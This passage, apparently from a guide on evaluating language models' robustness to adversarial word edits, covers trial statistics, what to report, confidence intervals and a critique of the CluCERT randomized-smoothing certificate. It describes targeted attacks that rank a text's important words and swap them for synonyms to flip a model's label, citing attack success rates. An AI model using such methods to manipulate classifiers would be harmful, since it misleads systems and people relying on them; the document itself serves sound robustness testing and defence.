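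An error in q_n can matter more than the number of trials. If the evaluator assumes q_n is 2% when it is actually 4%, the estimate of q_c will be about five percentage points too high, however many trials there are.

Longer texts make the problem worse. With 100 words, two of them critical, and three edits, the standard error after 1,000 random trials is about 13 points. Matching the precision of 1,000 hits would take about 110 times as many trials.

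Ranking the words in 1,000 film reviews by deletion takes 21,000 calls, and testing the edited reviews takes 1,000 more. The 14,200 random trials, each on a different review, take 28,400 calls, because the evaluator has to run both the original and the edited version. Ranking therefore saves less than a quarter of the calls in this example. It saves more on labelled reviews, since it needs only one fourteenth as many.

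Repeated trials on one review are not independent. Suppose an evaluator makes ten trials on each of 100 reviews, all of them hits, and each review fails either every time or never. The 1,000 trials then contain no more information than 100, and the standard error is 4 points instead of 1.3. The evaluator should calculate the uncertainty from the variation between reviews.

### What to report

The report should give readers enough detail to understand what the score measures and to repeat the test. The example values below are invented or come from the calculations for Model A.

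| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Model A, fixed version, no spell-checker or filter |
| Access | Scores for both labels, through an API |
| Edit budget | Three words per review, synonyms only |
| Query budget | 50 calls per review, including ranking |
| Selection rule | Three of the four words with the highest deletion scores |
| Edits reaching important words | 100% of targeted trials, 28% of random ones |
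| Number of draws | Ten per review |
| Mean and worst result | For random words, 24.2% of draws fail, and 93.7% of reviews fail at least once in ten draws |
| Label checks | Two people relabel 200 edited reviews without seeing the old labels |
| Random control | Three random words, with the same source of synonyms |

The edit budget should specify both the number and the share of words to edit. In the English tests by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, errors affected about 14% of the words in both sentence pairs and voice-assistant commands, but this meant an average of 3.8 errors per sentence pair and only 1.3 per command. Across all their languages, accuracy fell by about five points on the sentence pairs and less than one on the commands, and they attribute the larger fall to the greater number of errors. Testing several budgets is better still. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*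 (2026) edits 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words, changing one character in each selected word.

Giving only the worst result can hide improvements. When Romanou and colleagues put extra characters such as spaces and quotation marks around prompts for Claude Opus 4.5, the worst version lowered accuracy by an average of 1.87 points. The gap between the best and worst versions was 3.32 points, so the best version raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. NIST's *New Report* warns that benchmark reports may confuse different notions of performance. Giving the mean and the worst result without labeling them would be an example.

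The report should give the sample size for label checks. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check 100 examples of every kind of edit on every benchmark, and three experts to check 35 examples of the edits most likely to cause damage. Of all cases judged, 99.8% kept the crucial information. The overall figure is reassuring, but a small sample can miss problems with one kind of edit. Even if all 35 examples are fine, the true share of damaged questions could be as high as 8%.

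The random control should change the same number of words as the targeted test. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, show why a random control is useful. They masked up to 20 words in each text, one at a time, and measured how far a model's internal representation moved. With words ranked by gradient, the representation moved 1.93 times as far for texts that an attacker had altered as for ordinary ones. With 20 random words, the ratio was 1.88, so the ranking contributed little to the difference.

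The ranking did help detect attacks. On news stories altered by TextFooler, one detector scored 0.887 with gradient-ranked words and 0.775 with random ones. The random control may understate the benefit of ranking because 20 words is a large part of a short text. In a story of 43 words, 20 random words would include about nine of the 20 highest-ranked ones. Both conditions need the same number of edits, but the comparison is clearer when that number is small relative to the text.

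Every rate also needs a confidence interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It adds that if another model scores 87, the overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to prefer either.

Checking whether two intervals overlap can miss a real difference, though. With 1,000 questions per model, the intervals for scores of 83% and 87% still overlap slightly, but the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who wants to compare models should give an interval for the difference itself.

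ISED also recommends disclosing conflicts of interest. It advises withholding attack methods that would help people misuse a model, as well as part of any test set that developers might train on. For a word-edit test, the evaluator can usually publish the selection rule and the code while keeping some of the texts secret.

### Random edits as the basis of a guarantee

Evaluators can also use random edits to prove that small changes will not alter an answer. This is called randomized smoothing. The defences that hide random pixels or words and take a majority vote use this method.

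Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply this to language models that they can reach only through an API:

1. A language model rates the words by importance, and the program keeps only a fixed number of the highest-rated ones.
2. The program leaves a random selection of the remaining words unchanged and replaces the others with synonyms, producing 1,000 copies.
3. It groups the copies by similarity of meaning and discards all but the largest group.
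4. The model labels the copies that are left, and the majority decides the answer.
5. The program calculates the certified radius, the largest number of word changes that cannot alter the majority.

Let n be the number of words in the shortened text, s the number left unchanged in each copy and t the number that an attacker changes. The share of copies in which at least one of the attacker's words stays in place is

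Δ_t = 1 − C(n − t, s) ÷ C(n, s)

With two labels, Wang and colleagues certify t changes if

p − γ × Δ_t > 0.5

where p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and γ, between 0 and 1, limits how many of the affected copies can switch.

Suppose the program skips the shortening step for the film review and leaves four of the 20 words unchanged in each copy. Then Δ is 20% for one changed word and 36.8% for two. If "positive" gets 85% of the vote and every affected copy might switch (γ = 1), "positive" is guaranteed at least 65% after one change but only 48.2% after two. The second figure is less than half, so the certified radius is one word.

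CluCERT calculates a larger radius by setting γ close to p. With γ at 0.85, "positive" keeps 53.7% after two changes, so the radius is two. *CluCERT* (2025), a preprint, justifies this in its appendix by assuming that the model's label for a copy is roughly independent of whether the copy contains one of the attacker's words.

That assumption is doubtful when an attacker chooses the words the model relies on. Suppose the model labels 97% of copies that keep "moving" or "beautifully" as positive, and 78% of the others. The overall share is still 85%. An attacker who changes both words could lower it by up to 35.7 points, to 49.3%, so the certificate for two changes could be wrong.

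The proof also requires that a copy be the same before and after the attack if it keeps none of the words the attacker changed. This is true when the program masks the words it doesn't keep, but CluCERT replaces them with synonyms of the words in the input. If the attacker changes "moving" to "stirring", the program may choose from a different list of synonyms and produce a different copy. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that such changes don't affect the copies.

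With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film-review sentences, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for mathematics problems. An earlier method that masks random words reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on texts shortened in the same way. All these radii count changes to the shortened text, so they don't cover an edit to the original that changes which words the program keeps. The confidence level is 95%, so even if every assumption holds, up to about one certificate in 20 could be wrong because of sampling.

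The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to ChatGPT-3.5 itself, so it doesn't protect a customer who sends one ordinary query. The voting system may need up to 1,000 calls to label one text.

Schwinn and colleagues point out that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness and certificates give a lower bound. If a valid certificate covers 40% of inputs for changes of up to two words, and an attack with the same budget leaves 65% accuracy, worst-case robustness is between 40% and 65%. The attack and the certificate must apply to the same system and allow the same edits. If the attack is run on the plain model and the certificate applies to its voting version, the results do not give a range for either system.

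Wang and colleagues also attacked a voting system built on Vicuna, an open model. TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of the film-review sentences, compared with 52.3% under the earlier masking method. This result is consistent with the certificates for ChatGPT-3.5, because the model was different and the attack could change more words than a certificate covers.
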